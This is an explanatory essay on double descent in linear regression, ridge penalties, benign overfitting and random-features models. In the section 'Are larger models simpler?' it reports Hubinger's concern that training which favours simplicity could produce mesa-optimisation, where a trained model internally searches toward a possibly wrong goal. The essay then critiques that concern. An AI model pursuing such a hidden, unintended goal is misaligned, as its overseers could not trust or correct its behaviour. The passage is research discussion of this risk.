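The $j$th diagonal entry of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ is one over a squared length: that of the part of column $j$ which the other $d-1$ columns can't reproduce. This leftover part lies in a space of $n-d+1$ dimensions, so its squared length follows a chi-squared distribution with $n-d+1$ degrees of freedom. The reciprocal of such a variable has a mean of $1/(n-d-1)$, and there are $d$ entries to add up. When $d>n$, the rows and columns of $X$ swap roles. There is also the lost part of $\beta$ to count. A random $n$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space captures $n/d$ of a vector's squared length on average, so the fit loses the remaining $1-n/d$. Altogether:

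$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\beta-\beta\|^2=\begin{cases}\sigma^2\,\dfrac{d}{n-d-1} & d<n-1\\[2ex] \infty & n-1\le d\le n+1\\[1ex] \|\beta\|^2\Big(1-\dfrac nd\Big)+\sigma^2\,\dfrac{n}{d-n-1} & d>n+1\end{cases}$$

For $n=100$ this gives:

| Parameters $d$ | Noise term | Lost signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02σ² | 0 |
| 90 | 10σ² | 0 |
| 98 | 98σ² | 0 |
| 99–101 | infinite | at most 0.01‖β‖² |
| 110 | 11.1σ² | 0.09‖β‖² |
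| 200 | 1.01σ² | 0.50‖β‖² |
| 1,000 | 0.11σ² | 0.90‖β‖² |

Kasy (2026), in *Double descent in linear models*, explains why a quick estimate misses the peak. The matrix $X^\top X$ is on average $n$ times the identity, which suggests a noise term of $\sigma^2 d/n$. For $n=100$ and $d=90$, this gives $0.9\sigma^2$, but the correct value is $10\sigma^2$. The quick estimate inverts the average of $X^\top X$, whereas the error depends on the average of its inverse, which a few very small singular values of $X$ can make much larger.

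The mean error can be infinite without any single fit having an infinite error. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, derived how often large errors occur when $n$ and $d$ are fixed. For large $x$, the probability that the excess error exceeds $x$ shrinks like $x^{-(|d-n|+1)/2}$. At $d=n$ the exponent is $-1/2$, so an error 100 times as large is only about ten times as rare, and the mean diverges. At $d=98$ with 100 examples, the mean is finite but the variance isn't. Averaging 50 runs at the threshold will therefore give a finite peak, but one bad run may account for most of its height. This makes the sides of an unregularised peak a better place to compare theory with experiment than its exact top.

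Zhu and Lu also show that past the threshold the problem affects every linear rule that fits the training labels exactly, not just the minimum-norm solution. Fitting the labels exactly means fitting their noise as well, and they prove a lower bound on large errors that holds for all such rules.

The formula is exact for Gaussian inputs, but the peak doesn't depend on them. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) assumes Gaussian inputs for clarity, then relaxes the assumption. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) obtained the same peak in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* for a wide class of inputs, and for one kind of random nonlinear feature, in the limit of large $n$ and $d$. Below the threshold, the covariance of the inputs doesn't affect the error.

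### Missing variables count as noise

The formula treats $\sigma^2$ as a constant while $d$ changes, which suits a comparison between separate problems of different sizes. But when someone enlarges a model for a single problem, the variables left out of the smaller model still affect the labels. Belkin and colleagues show that if the model uses only some of the relevant variables, $\sigma^2$ becomes $\sigma^2+\|\beta_{\text{out}}\|^2$, where $\beta_{\text{out}}$ holds the true weights of the omitted ones. This is because, with independent Gaussian inputs, the omitted variables act exactly like label noise. A peak can therefore occur even when the labels are noise-free. Belkin and colleagues also prove this for a second model, which fits a noise-free function on a circle using a random selection of waves. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) extends that analysis to noisy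 data, again with exact formulas.

The order in which variables enter the model determines whether test error falls before it peaks. If they enter in random order, each adds too little signal to offset the extra variance, so error rises from the start until it reaches the threshold, and the curve is not strictly a double descent. If the most useful variables enter first, error falls at first. In one of Belkin and colleagues' examples, with 40 training examples, 100 variables and squared weights that shrink as $1/j^2$, their formula gives a test error of 1.04 with no variables, about 0.12 with 14 and 1.9 with 38. The linear theory therefore needs a sensible ordering of features to produce the first descent, but not to produce the peak.

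### When more data hurts

Nakkiran's example of sample-wise double descent has $d=1{,}000$, $\|\beta\|=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, so the labels have fairly little noise. With no data, the weights are all zero and the excess error is 1. The error falls to 0.51 with 500 examples and 0.19 with 900. It then rises to 1.11 with 990 examples, which is worse than having no data, and to almost 10 with 998. After the peak it falls again, to 1.11 with 1,010 examples and 0.01 with 2,000. It takes 1,054 examples to get a lower error than with 900.

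Two things happen as examples arrive in the range below $d$. Each one reveals another direction of $\beta$, which reduces the lost signal at a steady rate of $\|\beta\|^2/d$ per example. Each one also adds another equation that the weights must satisfy exactly, noise included. Nakkiran computed the cost of this. A new input $x$ increases the noise term by

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+\|(X^\top)^{+}x\|^2}{\|x_\perp\|^2}$$

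where $X^+$ is the pseudoinverse, the matrix that gives the minimum-norm solution, and $x_\perp$ is the part of $x$ that lies outside the directions already covered. The denominator is about $d-n$, so an additional example costs little when $n$ is small and a great deal when $n$ is nearly $d$. Once $n$ exceeds $d$, the weights no longer have to satisfy every equation. New examples then average the noise out, and more data helps again.

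For large $d$, the turning point is at about $n=d(1-\sigma/\|\beta\|)$, which gives the 900 above. Noisier labels make it occur at a smaller $n$. If $\sigma$ is as large as $\|\beta\|$, every example from the first one up to the threshold makes the model worse.

More data reduces the bias here but increases the variance, which is an unfamiliar trade-off. With $\gamma=n/d$, the squared bias is $(1-\gamma)^2\|\beta\|^2$ and the variance is about $\gamma(1-\gamma)\|\beta\|^2+\sigma^2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Only the last term diverges as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Part of the lost signal is variance in the sense of Geman and colleagues, because it depends on which directions the training set covers, although some accounts, including Kasy's, call all of it "bias".

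### Three conditions for a peak

The sum that produces the peak multiplies three things together, and if any of them is zero the product is too. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, turned this into three conditions for a peak:

1. The training inputs have small but non-zero singular values, so that $1/s_r$ is large.
2. The test inputs vary along the corresponding directions $v_r$.
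3. The best linear model leaves errors $e$ on the training data, and these have a component in the corresponding pattern $u_r$.

They then removed the conditions one at a time, using three public datasets (house prices in California, the progression of diabetes, and national life expectancy) and a synthetic one. In each, ordinary linear regression had a sharp spike in test error where the number of training examples equalled the number of parameters. To remove the first condition, they set every singular value below a cutoff to zero. For the second, they projected the test inputs onto directions in which the training inputs vary strongly. For the third, they fitted a linear model to the entire dataset and replaced all the labels with its predictions, so that the true relation became exactly linear. Each removal prevented the spike in all four datasets. *Double Descent Demystified*, a later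 version of the same work in ICLR Blogposts, reports only that the first two removals reduced or eliminated the spike, depending on the cutoff.

The third test, replacing the labels, is the most informative. Almost any theory would predict the result of discarding small singular values, just as it would predict the result of adding a ridge penalty or stopping early. Projecting the test inputs changes what the model is tested on. Replacing the labels leaves the inputs and the fitting procedure unchanged, and the model still only just fits its data at the threshold, yet the peak disappears. Barely fitting the data is therefore not enough to cause a peak in linear regression. The labels must also contain something that the model can't represent.

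Schaeffer and colleagues stress that the part of the labels a linear model can't capture need not be random noise. Misspecification is enough, for instance when the true relation is curved and no straight line matches it. The linear account could therefore explain the peaks that the 2019 experiments found with clean labels on CIFAR-100 and in translation, although it doesn't establish that misfit caused them.

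The mechanism also works in the other direction. In the later version, altering the training errors $e$ to line up with the weakest pattern $u_r$ raised test error by a factor of between 10 and 1,000 without changing training error.

### A peak from unfinished training

In *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues (2021) found a peak even when the labels are clean and the true relation is linear, a case the third condition appears to exclude. They ran gradient descent for a limited number of steps, whereas the derivations so far assume an exact fit.

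Gradient descent learns each direction at its own speed. With learning rate $\alpha$, each step multiplies the remaining error along $v_r$ by $1-\alpha\lambda_r$, where $\lambda_r=s_r^2/n$. If $\lambda_r$ is tiny, the weights in that direction barely move from where they started. Kuzborskij and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps the excess error is, with high probability and leaving out constants and logarithms, at most about

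$$\Big[(1-\alpha\lambda_{\min})^{2T}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big]\|\beta\|^2$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero $\lambda_r$. Since $\lambda_{\min}$ dips towards zero as $d$ approaches $n$ and recovers afterwards, the first term peaks there. A peak in an upper bound is not yet a peak in the error, but they also saw one in simulations with 20 examples and up to 100 parameters.

This peak differs from the earlier one, though the same small singular values cause both. With clean labels and inputs that vary equally in all directions, a suitably small learning rate never takes the weights further from $\beta$ than they were at the start, so the peak can't be higher than the initial error. It also shrinks as training continues. A peak due to noise has no such limit, and it grows with training because gradient descent needs many steps to fit the noise in the directions with small singular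 values. When both causes are present, the bound of Kuzborskij and colleagues gains terms that increase with $\sigma^2$ and with $1/\lambda_{\min}$.

Training for longer should thus show which of the two is at work. Liu and Flanigan (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, in effect ran this test on random-features models that classified handwritten digits. Low learning rates, large batches and badly scaled features all reduced or removed the peak, and ten times as many training steps brought it back in every case. When they solved for the weights directly, test error at the threshold approached that of random guessing. Their peak behaves like the one that comes from noise or misfit, and the clean-label optimisation peak seems to contribute little to it. The extra training typically lasted 200 to 400 times as long as the models took to reach zero training error.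 Liu and Flanigan conclude that people who train classifiers in practice are unlikely to see a strong peak.

### What a ridge penalty does

A ridge penalty limits the damage more deliberately. Ridge regression minimises $\|Xw-y\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2$ (this $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with the $\lambda_r$ above). In each direction it replaces the factor $1/s_r$ with

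$$\frac{s_r}{s_r^2+\lambda}$$

which can never exceed $1/(2\sqrt\lambda)$, however small $s_r$ becomes. The price is that the true weights shrink as well, by a factor of $s_r^2/(s_r^2+\lambda)$. In the two-point example, a penalty of $\lambda=1$ changes the estimate from (−3, 0) to (−0.46, 0.69) and the squared distance from 17 to 2.2.

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, asked whether a well-chosen penalty removes the peak completely. For independent Gaussian inputs with variance one, a truly linear relation and noise of constant variance, they proved that it does. The expected excess error is

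$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\lambda^2\|\beta\|^2/d+\sigma^2 s_i^2}{(s_i^2+\lambda)^2}$$

where $s_i$ counts as zero if there are fewer than $i$ singular values. Each term with a non-zero $s_i$ is smallest at the same penalty, $\lambda=d\sigma^2/\|\beta\|^2$, whatever the value of $s_i$. The best penalty therefore doesn't depend on the number of examples. Substituting it leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\sigma^2}{s_i^2+d\sigma^2/\|\beta\|^2}$$

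and the rest follows quickly. Adding a row to a matrix never reduces any of its singular values, and every term in this sum falls as $s_i$ rises, so another example can't increase the expected error. The proof holds for every $n$, $d$, $\beta$ and $\sigma$, and not just in the limit of large models. Penalties above the optimum also give curves that never rise with more data.

In the example with 1,000 parameters, the best penalty is 10. With that penalty and 900 examples, the excess error is about 0.15, compared with 0.19 for the minimum-norm solution. With 1,000 examples, it is about 0.10, while the minimum-norm solution's mean excess error is infinite.

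A similar theorem covers model size. When a model is trained on a random projection of the inputs onto $d$ dimensions, with the best penalty for each $d$, increasing $d$ never makes it worse.

The theorem's assumptions matter. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a problem with two possible inputs in which error rises with more data even under the best ridge penalty. With probability 0.98 the input is (1, 0) and the label is 1; otherwise the input is (0, 1) and the label is 20 or −20 at random. The best ridge fit has an expected error below 8.157 with one example and above 8.179 with two. All the noise is in the second direction, which calls for a strong penalty, but the same $\lambda$ also shrinks the coefficient in the noise-free direction. The increase is only about 0.3%, in a problem designed to produce it, so the example shows a limit of the theorem more than a practical risk.

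They conjectured that the result survives when Gaussian inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Patil and Du (2023) proved this in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* for the limit where $n$ and $d$ grow at a fixed ratio. Their version doesn't require Gaussian inputs or a linear relation, but it does require the problems being compared to have the same signal-to-noise ratio. It also doesn't settle the conjecture for a fixed number of examples. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) extends the result to test data from a different distribution than the training data.

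All of these results assume the best penalty, whose formula contains $\sigma^2$ and $\|\beta\|^2$, which are unknown in practice. But Hastie and colleagues prove that choosing $\lambda$ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests the model on each training example after fitting it to all the others, does as well as the best penalty in the limit of large $n$ and $d$. They also describe problems, well past the threshold, where the best penalty is zero.

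Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the remedy in settings the theory doesn't cover. On images of clothing, a tuned penalty removed the peaks in a random-features model's test error, both as the number of examples grew and as the number of features grew. They also tested the five-layer CNN on CIFAR-100, one of the networks whose test error had peaked without added label noise. When they tuned weight decay separately for each width, its test error fell almost steadily as the network grew. No single setting was best at every width, so enlarging a network while keeping its weight decay constant can still produce the peak.

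## Why can error fall again when a linear model has more parameters than data?

Past the interpolation threshold, a linear model can fit its training data exactly in infinitely many ways. With $n$ examples and $d>n$ parameters, the training inputs span only $n$ directions. Weight in the other $d-n$ directions does not change the training predictions, so an exact fit can have any amount of it, but large amounts make predictions for new inputs very poor. Whether error falls again depends on which exact fit the training procedure reaches.

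### Where gradient descent ends up

Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the minimum-norm solution, even though nothing in the loss penalises large weights. On the squared error, each step is

$$w_{k+1}=w_k+t\,X^\top(y-Xw_k)$$

where $t$ is the step size. Multiplying any vector by $X^\top$ gives a weighted sum of the training inputs. So if $w_0=0$, the weights are such a sum at every step, and they never move in a direction that the training inputs don't cover. Hastie and colleagues note that the steps converge to a least-squares solution if $t$ is at most one over the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X$. Past the threshold, only one exact fit is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Every other exact fit equals that one plus a perpendicular piece, so it has a larger norm.

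If the earlier example with two weights has only the input (−1, 3) with label 3, every point on the line $-w_1+3w_2=3$ fits it. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves in the direction (−1, 3) until it reaches this line at (−0.3, 0.9), the point on the line nearest the origin. This preference for small weights comes from the starting point. From (3, 1), gradient descent would end at (2.7, 1.9), which fits just as well but has a squared norm of 10.9 instead of 0.9.

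### Fitting noise with smaller weights

Extra features let the model fit the same labels with a smaller weight norm. If we add columns to $X$, the old solution still fits with the new weights set to zero, so the minimum norm can't increase. It usually decreases, because the model can fit the labels with more, smaller weights.

The same spreading makes noise less harmful. Suppose there is one training example, its label is wrong by 1, and each of the $d$ features is +1 or −1 at random. The minimum-norm way to fit the mistake gives each feature a weight of size $1/d$, with the sign that the feature has in that example. On the training input, the $d$ contributions add up to 1. On a new input, their signs are random, so they mostly cancel, and the mean squared error from the mistake is $1/d$. With 100 features, the model still fits the wrong label exactly, but this error is a hundredth of what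 it would be with one feature. For $n$ examples and Gaussian inputs, the corresponding error is the noise term from the last section, $\sigma^2 n/(d-n-1)$.

### Shah's puzzle

Nakkiran and colleagues had speculated that only about one model fits the data at the threshold, whereas with more parameters there are many that fit and training can select among them. Rohin Shah objected in the Alignment Newsletter in 2019 that this doesn't explain the peak. Whatever favours simple models acts throughout training, whether or not the parameters outnumber the examples, so it should also have favoured a simple model at the threshold.

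Shah tentatively suggests that a preference for simplicity can affect the model only if the parameters can move in some direction without changing the training error. Each training example removes one such direction, so none is left when there are as many examples as parameters. Adding more parameters creates new directions in which the model can become simpler.

This is exactly right for linear regression, as long as the preference only breaks ties. Gradient descent run to convergence never trades fit for smaller weights, so it can favour small weights only among solutions that fit equally well, and at $d=n$ there is just one. There is also just one below the threshold, but there the model can't fit every label exactly, and the noise partly averages out. A ridge penalty trades fit for smaller weights, so it works at any model size, and a well-tuned one removes the peak. Shah's objection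 is therefore sound for explicit regularisation.

One or two spare directions do little, though. With 100 examples and 102 parameters, there are two spare directions, and the noise term is still $100\sigma^2$. It falls to $\sigma^2$ only when there are about as many spare directions as examples.

Shah had a related complaint about the 2018 paper that named double descent: its experiments seemed to change the learning method at the threshold. The random-features experiments used the norm to choose a model only once several models fitted the data perfectly, which to Shah looked like turning on regularisation halfway through. The gradient descent result answers this, because the same procedure, started from zero, gives ordinary least squares on one side of the threshold and the minimum-norm fit on the other. The complaint is stronger for the paper's other experiments. Those with decision trees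 used a single tree up to the threshold and averaged several trees beyond it. Neural networks below the threshold started with weights from the previous, smaller network, while those above it started with new weights. By Shah's reading of the plots, test accuracy at the threshold was about 80% with reused weights and 85% without, and without them the peak was small enough to be noise.

### A second descent that ends too high

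A large model may still predict poorly even though error falls after the peak. In the formula from the last section, the noise term falls as the model grows past the threshold, but the lost signal, $\|\beta\|^2(1-n/d)$, rises. Hastie and colleagues prove that for large $n$ and $d$ the same holds without Gaussian inputs. Their proof requires the input variables to be independent, with mean zero, variance one and a finite moment of some order above four, and the true relation to be linear in exactly the variables that the model uses.

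Kasy plots a case with $n=100$, $\|\beta\|=2$ and $\sigma^2=1$. The exact Gaussian formulas give these averages:

| Parameters $d$ | Excess error | Squared norm of fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 4.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 5.02 |
| 110 | 11.5 | 14.7 |
| 200 | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.71 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 3.97 | 0.05 |

In the second descent, error falls until about $d=200$, where it is still far higher than for the small models, and then climbs back towards 4, the excess error from setting every weight to zero. In general, the low point is at $d/n=\sqrt{s}/(\sqrt{s}-1)$, where $s=\|\beta\|^2/\sigma^2$ is the signal-to-noise ratio. If $s$ is 1 or less, there is no low point, and no model past the threshold has lower error than all-zero weights.

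This comparison is biased against large models because the rows describe separate problems and a larger model never has access to anything a smaller one lacked.

### Features that smaller models leave out

Belkin and colleagues give the large model that advantage. The label depends linearly on $D$ independent standard Gaussian variables, plus Gaussian noise, and the model uses $p$ of them picked at random. For $p\ge n+2$, their formula for the expected test error rearranges to

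$$\sigma^2+\|\beta\|^2\Big(1-\frac nD\Big)+\Big[\sigma^2+\|\beta\|^2\Big(1-\frac pD\Big)\Big]\frac{n}{p-n-1}$$

The middle term doesn't contain $p$. Adding a variable lets the model use that variable's signal, but the same $n$ examples then have to cover one more direction, and on average the gain and the loss cancel. The whole second descent comes from the last term, which shrinks because fewer missing variables act as noise and because the model can spread the noise over more weights. Using all $D$ variables is therefore always best past the threshold. Belkin and colleagues show that this choice is also best overall, for $D>n+1$, when $\|\beta\|^2/\sigma^2$ exceeds $D/(D-n-1)$.

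In the example from the last section, where the signal-to-noise ratio is 25, using all 100 variables gives a test error of 0.67. This is the lowest error only if the variables are added in random order. If the most useful variables are added first, 14 of them give an error of about 0.12. The curve still ends at 0.67, because both orderings end with the same full model. In this example, very large models therefore do best when nobody knows which variables matter.

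The noisy Fourier model in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* behaves similarly. According to the paper's formulas, when waves are chosen at random, the full model is best if the noise has less total energy than the signal, and a model with no waves is best if the noise has more.

Hastie and colleagues treat a more general version, in which the omitted variables may be infinite in number. All variables are independent with mean zero, variance one and slightly more than eight finite moments. If the model's features carry a fraction $\kappa$ of the total signal $r^2$, then as $n$ and $d$ grow with $d/n\to\gamma>1$, the excess error tends to

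$$r^2(1-\kappa)+r^2\kappa\Big(1-\frac1\gamma\Big)+\frac{r^2(1-\kappa)+\sigma^2}{\gamma-1}$$

They let the missing fraction shrink as $1-\kappa=(1+\gamma)^{-a}$. When $r^2>\sigma^2$ and $a$ is small enough ($a\le 1+\sigma^2/r^2$ is sufficient), the lowest point of the whole curve lies past the threshold. The best model can be only slightly better than setting all weights to zero. With $r^2=5$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $a=1$, it has about 5.3 parameters per example and an excess error of 4.6, compared with 5 for all-zero weights. Beyond that size, the error rises again. With a well-tuned ridge penalty, the best size in this setting is close to $\gamma=1$, where the unpenalised model has its highest error.

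In this version, independent features can't make the largest model best, because each new feature carries only its own small part of the signal. Hastie and colleagues instead let the features share information. A few hidden variables $z$ determine the label, and each feature is a noisy measurement of them, $x_j=w_j^\top z+u_j$. Adding features then averages out the measurement noise $u_j$. For natural choices of the parameters, error keeps falling as $\gamma$ increases past the threshold and is lowest as $\gamma\to\infty$.

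### Random features

Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, found the same behaviour in a random-features model, a two-layer network that trains only its last layer. The inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere of radius $\sqrt m$ in $m$ dimensions. The model is

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,\varphi\big(\theta_i^\top x/\sqrt m\big)$$

with random, frozen $\theta_i$ from the same sphere, a nonlinear function $\varphi$, and weights $a_i$ fitted with a ridge penalty $\lambda$. The true function has a linear part of squared size $F_1^2$ and a random nonlinear part of variance $F_*^2$, and the labels have noise of variance $\tau^2$.

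The theorem covers the limit in which $N$, $n$ and $m$ all grow in fixed proportion. It requires mild conditions on $\varphi$ that the common choices satisfy. For every fixed $\lambda>0$, the excess error tends to

$$F_1^2\,\mathcal B+(\tau^2+F_*^2)\,\mathcal V+F_*^2$$

where $\mathcal B$ and $\mathcal V$ are explicit functions of $N/m$, $n/m$, $\varphi$ and $\lambda$. If one then lets $\lambda$ go to zero, both functions become infinite at $N=n$, and both fall strictly as $N$ increases beyond it. In the cases that Mei and Montanari plotted, the lowest error of all was at $N/m\to\infty$.

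The penalty goes to zero only after the dimensions go to infinity, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the exact minimum-norm fit. Mei and Montanari conjecture that the same result holds for that fit.

The formula multiplies the nonlinear part of the true function by the same factor $\mathcal V$ as the noise. With this little data relative to the dimension, the model can learn only the linear part, so the rest acts as noise. Mei and Montanari checked this with 300 examples in 100 dimensions. They started with a linear function and added either noise, a squared term, or a product of two inputs, each with variance 0.5. The three error curves nearly coincided. The peak remains even when the labels are noise-free and the true function is linear, because a finite set of random features can't represent a linear function exactly.

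Hastie and colleagues' hidden-variable model helps explain why a wider model keeps improving. Each feature $\varphi(\theta_i^\top x/\sqrt m)$ is the sum of a constant, a multiple of $\theta_i^\top x$, and a remainder uncorrelated with both. The linear term is a measurement of $x$, and the remainder acts as measurement noise.

In very wide models this remainder also acts as a ridge penalty, which Mei and Montanari call "self-induced" regularisation. The strength of this built-in penalty is proportional to $\mu_*^2/\mu_1^2$, where $\mu_1=\mathbb E[G\varphi(G)]$ is the strength of the linear piece, $G$ is a standard Gaussian variable, and $\mu_*^2$ is the variance of the remainder. It therefore depends on $\varphi$ and not on the data. As in the last section, the ideal penalty is proportional to the ratio of noise to signal, which here is $(\tau^2+F_*^2)/F_1^2$. If the built-in penalty is already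 stronger than the ideal, adding more can only increase the error, so the best $\lambda$ is zero.

Mei and Montanari prove that this happens above a critical signal-to-noise ratio. Their expression for the ratio simplifies to $\mu_1^2/\mu_*^2$, which is about 2.75 for the common choice $\varphi(x)=\max(x,0)$. Below that ratio, some explicit penalty helps. (Their formal statement reverses the two inequalities, but the abstract and the plots have them right.)

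### Hiding noise in weak directions

A linear model can have a built-in penalty without random features. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when a minimum-norm fit to noisy labels predicts almost as well as the best linear rule, a result called benign overfitting. Whether this happens depends on how the variance of the inputs is spread across directions.

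Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix, that is, the variance along each principal direction. Two quantities measure how many directions there are, in effect, after the first $k$:

$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

If the remaining eigenvalues are all equal, both simply count them. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k\ge bn$, where $b$ is a constant. The theorem assumes that the inputs are a linear transformation of independent variables without heavy tails, that the best prediction is linear, and that the noise has no heavy tails either. Leaving out constants, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ then adds

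$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\Big)$$

to the error, provided $k^*$ is a small enough fraction of $n$. If it isn't, the noise adds at least a constant multiple of $\sigma^2$. The model learns the $k^*$ strong directions as in ordinary regression, at a cost of $k^*/n$, and spreads the leftover noise over the weak ones, at a cost of $n/R_{k^*}$. A separate bound limits how much of the signal is lost. With more and more data, that loss disappears if $r_0/n$ goes to zero and $\|\beta\|^2\lambda_1$ stays bounded.

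Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten strong directions with variance 1, and 100,000 weak ones with variance 0.0001. Ignoring constants, noise adds $0.01\sigma^2$ to the error through the strong directions and $0.01\sigma^2$ through the weak ones. The weak variances sum to 10, so they act on the strong directions like a ridge penalty of 10. The squared singular values in the strong directions are around 1,000, so the penalty shrinks the strong weights by only about 1%. If all the directions had equal variance, noise would add about as little error, but the model would lose 99% of the signal. Benign overfitting needs a small $r_0$ and a large $R_{k^*}$ relative to $n$, and equal variances make both equal to $d$, so the two conditions can't hold together.

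Such spectra are very special in infinitely many dimensions with a fixed covariance. Bartlett and colleagues show that eigenvalues of the form $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$ qualify only if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta>1$ (here $\beta$ is an exponent). The conditions are less strict in finite dimensions, where the main eigenvalues can shrink exponentially fast if the inputs also have a small, equal variance in each of many more than $n$ dimensions. The total of this extra variance must be small compared with $n$, but not exponentially small.

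The theorem doesn't apply directly to very wide networks in the lazy regime, because their features aren't a linear transformation of independent variables. These networks can still have slowly shrinking eigenvalues in a huge but finite number of dimensions, which looks promising.

### Are larger models simpler?

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued in *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* (2019) that training at the threshold has perhaps one realistic way to fit the noise, while a larger model offers many, so training can settle on the simplest. Soon afterwards, Hubinger concluded that larger models past the threshold are simpler than smaller ones. Hubinger reasoned that both fit the training data equally well, so the larger models' lower test error must come from the biases of the training process, and if those biases favour simplicity, the larger models must be simpler. Hubinger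 worried that a strong preference for simplicity might favour mesa-optimisation, in which a trained model itself searches for ways to reach some goal, perhaps the wrong one. Such a search procedure can be a compact way to produce complicated behaviour.

Linear regression supports part of this explanation. If "simple" means "small norm", adding features to a model that fits the data exactly always leaves an exact fit at least as simple, because the larger model can still use the smaller one's fit. But this is true whether or not test error falls.

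Lower test error doesn't necessarily imply a simpler model. In Kasy's example, the models with 200 and 1,000 parameters both fit their training data perfectly. The 200-parameter model predicts better, yet its squared norm is six times as large. A smaller norm helps when the weights it removes were mostly fitting noise, and hurts when they were carrying signal. Which effect dominates depends on the spectrum and the features, as in the theorems above, and can't be determined from the norm alone.

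Norm is also a poor measure of the kind of simplicity Hubinger's argument needs. Doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves the function unchanged but divides the squared norm by four. A function with small weights spread over a million random features may be smooth, but it need not have a short description, and we can't tell from its norm whether it carries out a search. Wilson supports Hubinger somewhat better by reporting that larger models in the second descent can be more compressible, since compressibility is closer to having a short description.

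Shah mainly questioned whether the argument was relevant to powerful AI systems. Biases matter when a network has more parameters than it needs to fit its data, but Shah expected these systems to have far too few, and pointed out that even the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, underfitted. Later language models have mostly stayed below the interpolation threshold too, because they train on a single pass through the text. If developers start repeating scarce text many times, Hubinger's question will matter more, but a result about weight norms in linear regression won't answer it.

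## Does a curve with several peaks require nonlinearity?

Every linear-model curve so far has had a single peak, but linear regression can also produce several peaks, with no nonlinear function involved. In *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020) found two peaks in the same model and called them the "linear" and the "nonlinear" peak. "Nonlinear" describes the activation function, the fixed function that a network applies to each unit's input. Both peaks occur in a random-features model, which is linear in its trained parameters, so the second peak is not evidence of something linear models lack.

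### The linear and the nonlinear peak

In regression on raw inputs, the number of parameters $p$ equals the number of input variables $d$, so the curve can't show which one determines where the peak falls. With random features, $p$ and $d$ can differ. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained a model with ten random features per input variable on increasing numbers of examples $n$. The true relation was linear, with noise in the labels. When the noise had five times the variance of the signal and the activation was tanh (a smooth S-shaped function), test error peaked at $n=d$ and again at $n=p$. When the noise had half the variance of the signal, only the peak at $n=p$ was visible. d'Ascoli and colleagues call the two-peaked curve triple descent, although error usually doesn't fall before the first peak.

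Their explanation splits each feature into a linear piece and a remainder, as Mei and Montanari's analysis does. In high dimensions a feature behaves like

$$\varphi\big(\theta^\top x/\sqrt d\big)\;\to\;\sqrt{\zeta}\,\frac{\theta^\top x}{\sqrt d}+\sqrt{\eta-\zeta}\;w$$

where $w$ acts as independent Gaussian noise, $\eta=\mathbb E[\varphi(G)^2]$, $\zeta=(\mathbb E[\varphi'(G)])^2$ and $G$ is a standard Gaussian variable. The ratio $r=\zeta/\eta$ measures how linear the activation is. It is 1 for a linear function, about 0.92 for tanh, 0.5 for ReLU (the function $\max(x,0)$) and 0 for the absolute value. (The figure for ReLU counts its constant part as nonlinear; without the constant it is about 0.73.)

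The linear pieces and the remainders have different thresholds. The linear pieces of all $p$ features are combinations of the same $d$ inputs, so $d$ examples already cover every direction they have. If the activation is linear, there are no remainders, and the model's small singular values and only peak occur at $n=d$. The remainders have up to $p$ directions, so including them lets the feature matrix keep gaining rank until $n=p$, and its smallest singular values approach zero only there. At $n=d$ the remainders raise the small singular values that the linear piece would have alone, much as a ridge penalty would. A rounded peak can survive at $n=d$ because the norm of the network's linear part still has a maximum there, though the norm of the network's trained weights doesn't.

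The activation sets the relative size of the peaks. With very noisy labels and ten features per input, a more linear activation gives a higher peak at $n=d$ and a lower one at $n=p$. The absolute value gives only the peak at $n=p$, and a linear activation gives only the peak at $n=d$.

d'Ascoli and colleagues split the variance of the predictions by source and found that the linear peak, at $n=d$, comes only from label noise, so it disappears when the labels are clean. The nonlinear peak, at $n=p$, comes from both label noise and the random choice of features, so it survives clean labels. Near $n=p$, two models with different random features make very different predictions. Averaging ten such models flattens the nonlinear peak but hardly changes the linear one, and a small ridge penalty has the same effect. In fully trained three-layer networks with 196 inputs, which learned to copy another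 network's noisy outputs, weight decay and averaging also reduced the nonlinear peak much more than the linear one.

They conclude that regularisation can't suppress the linear peak, since the nonlinearity has already regularised it. This conclusion probably depends on how small their penalties were. In the comparison with ReLU features, they raised the penalty from 0.00001 to 0.001. By the formulas of the last section, a very wide ReLU model has a built-in penalty of about 0.09 in the same units when $n=d$, so the change raised the total penalty by around 1%. The ideal total for labels this noisy is about 1.25, which would presumably remove the linear peak here too, as it does in ordinary linear regression.

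### A further peak at a much larger size

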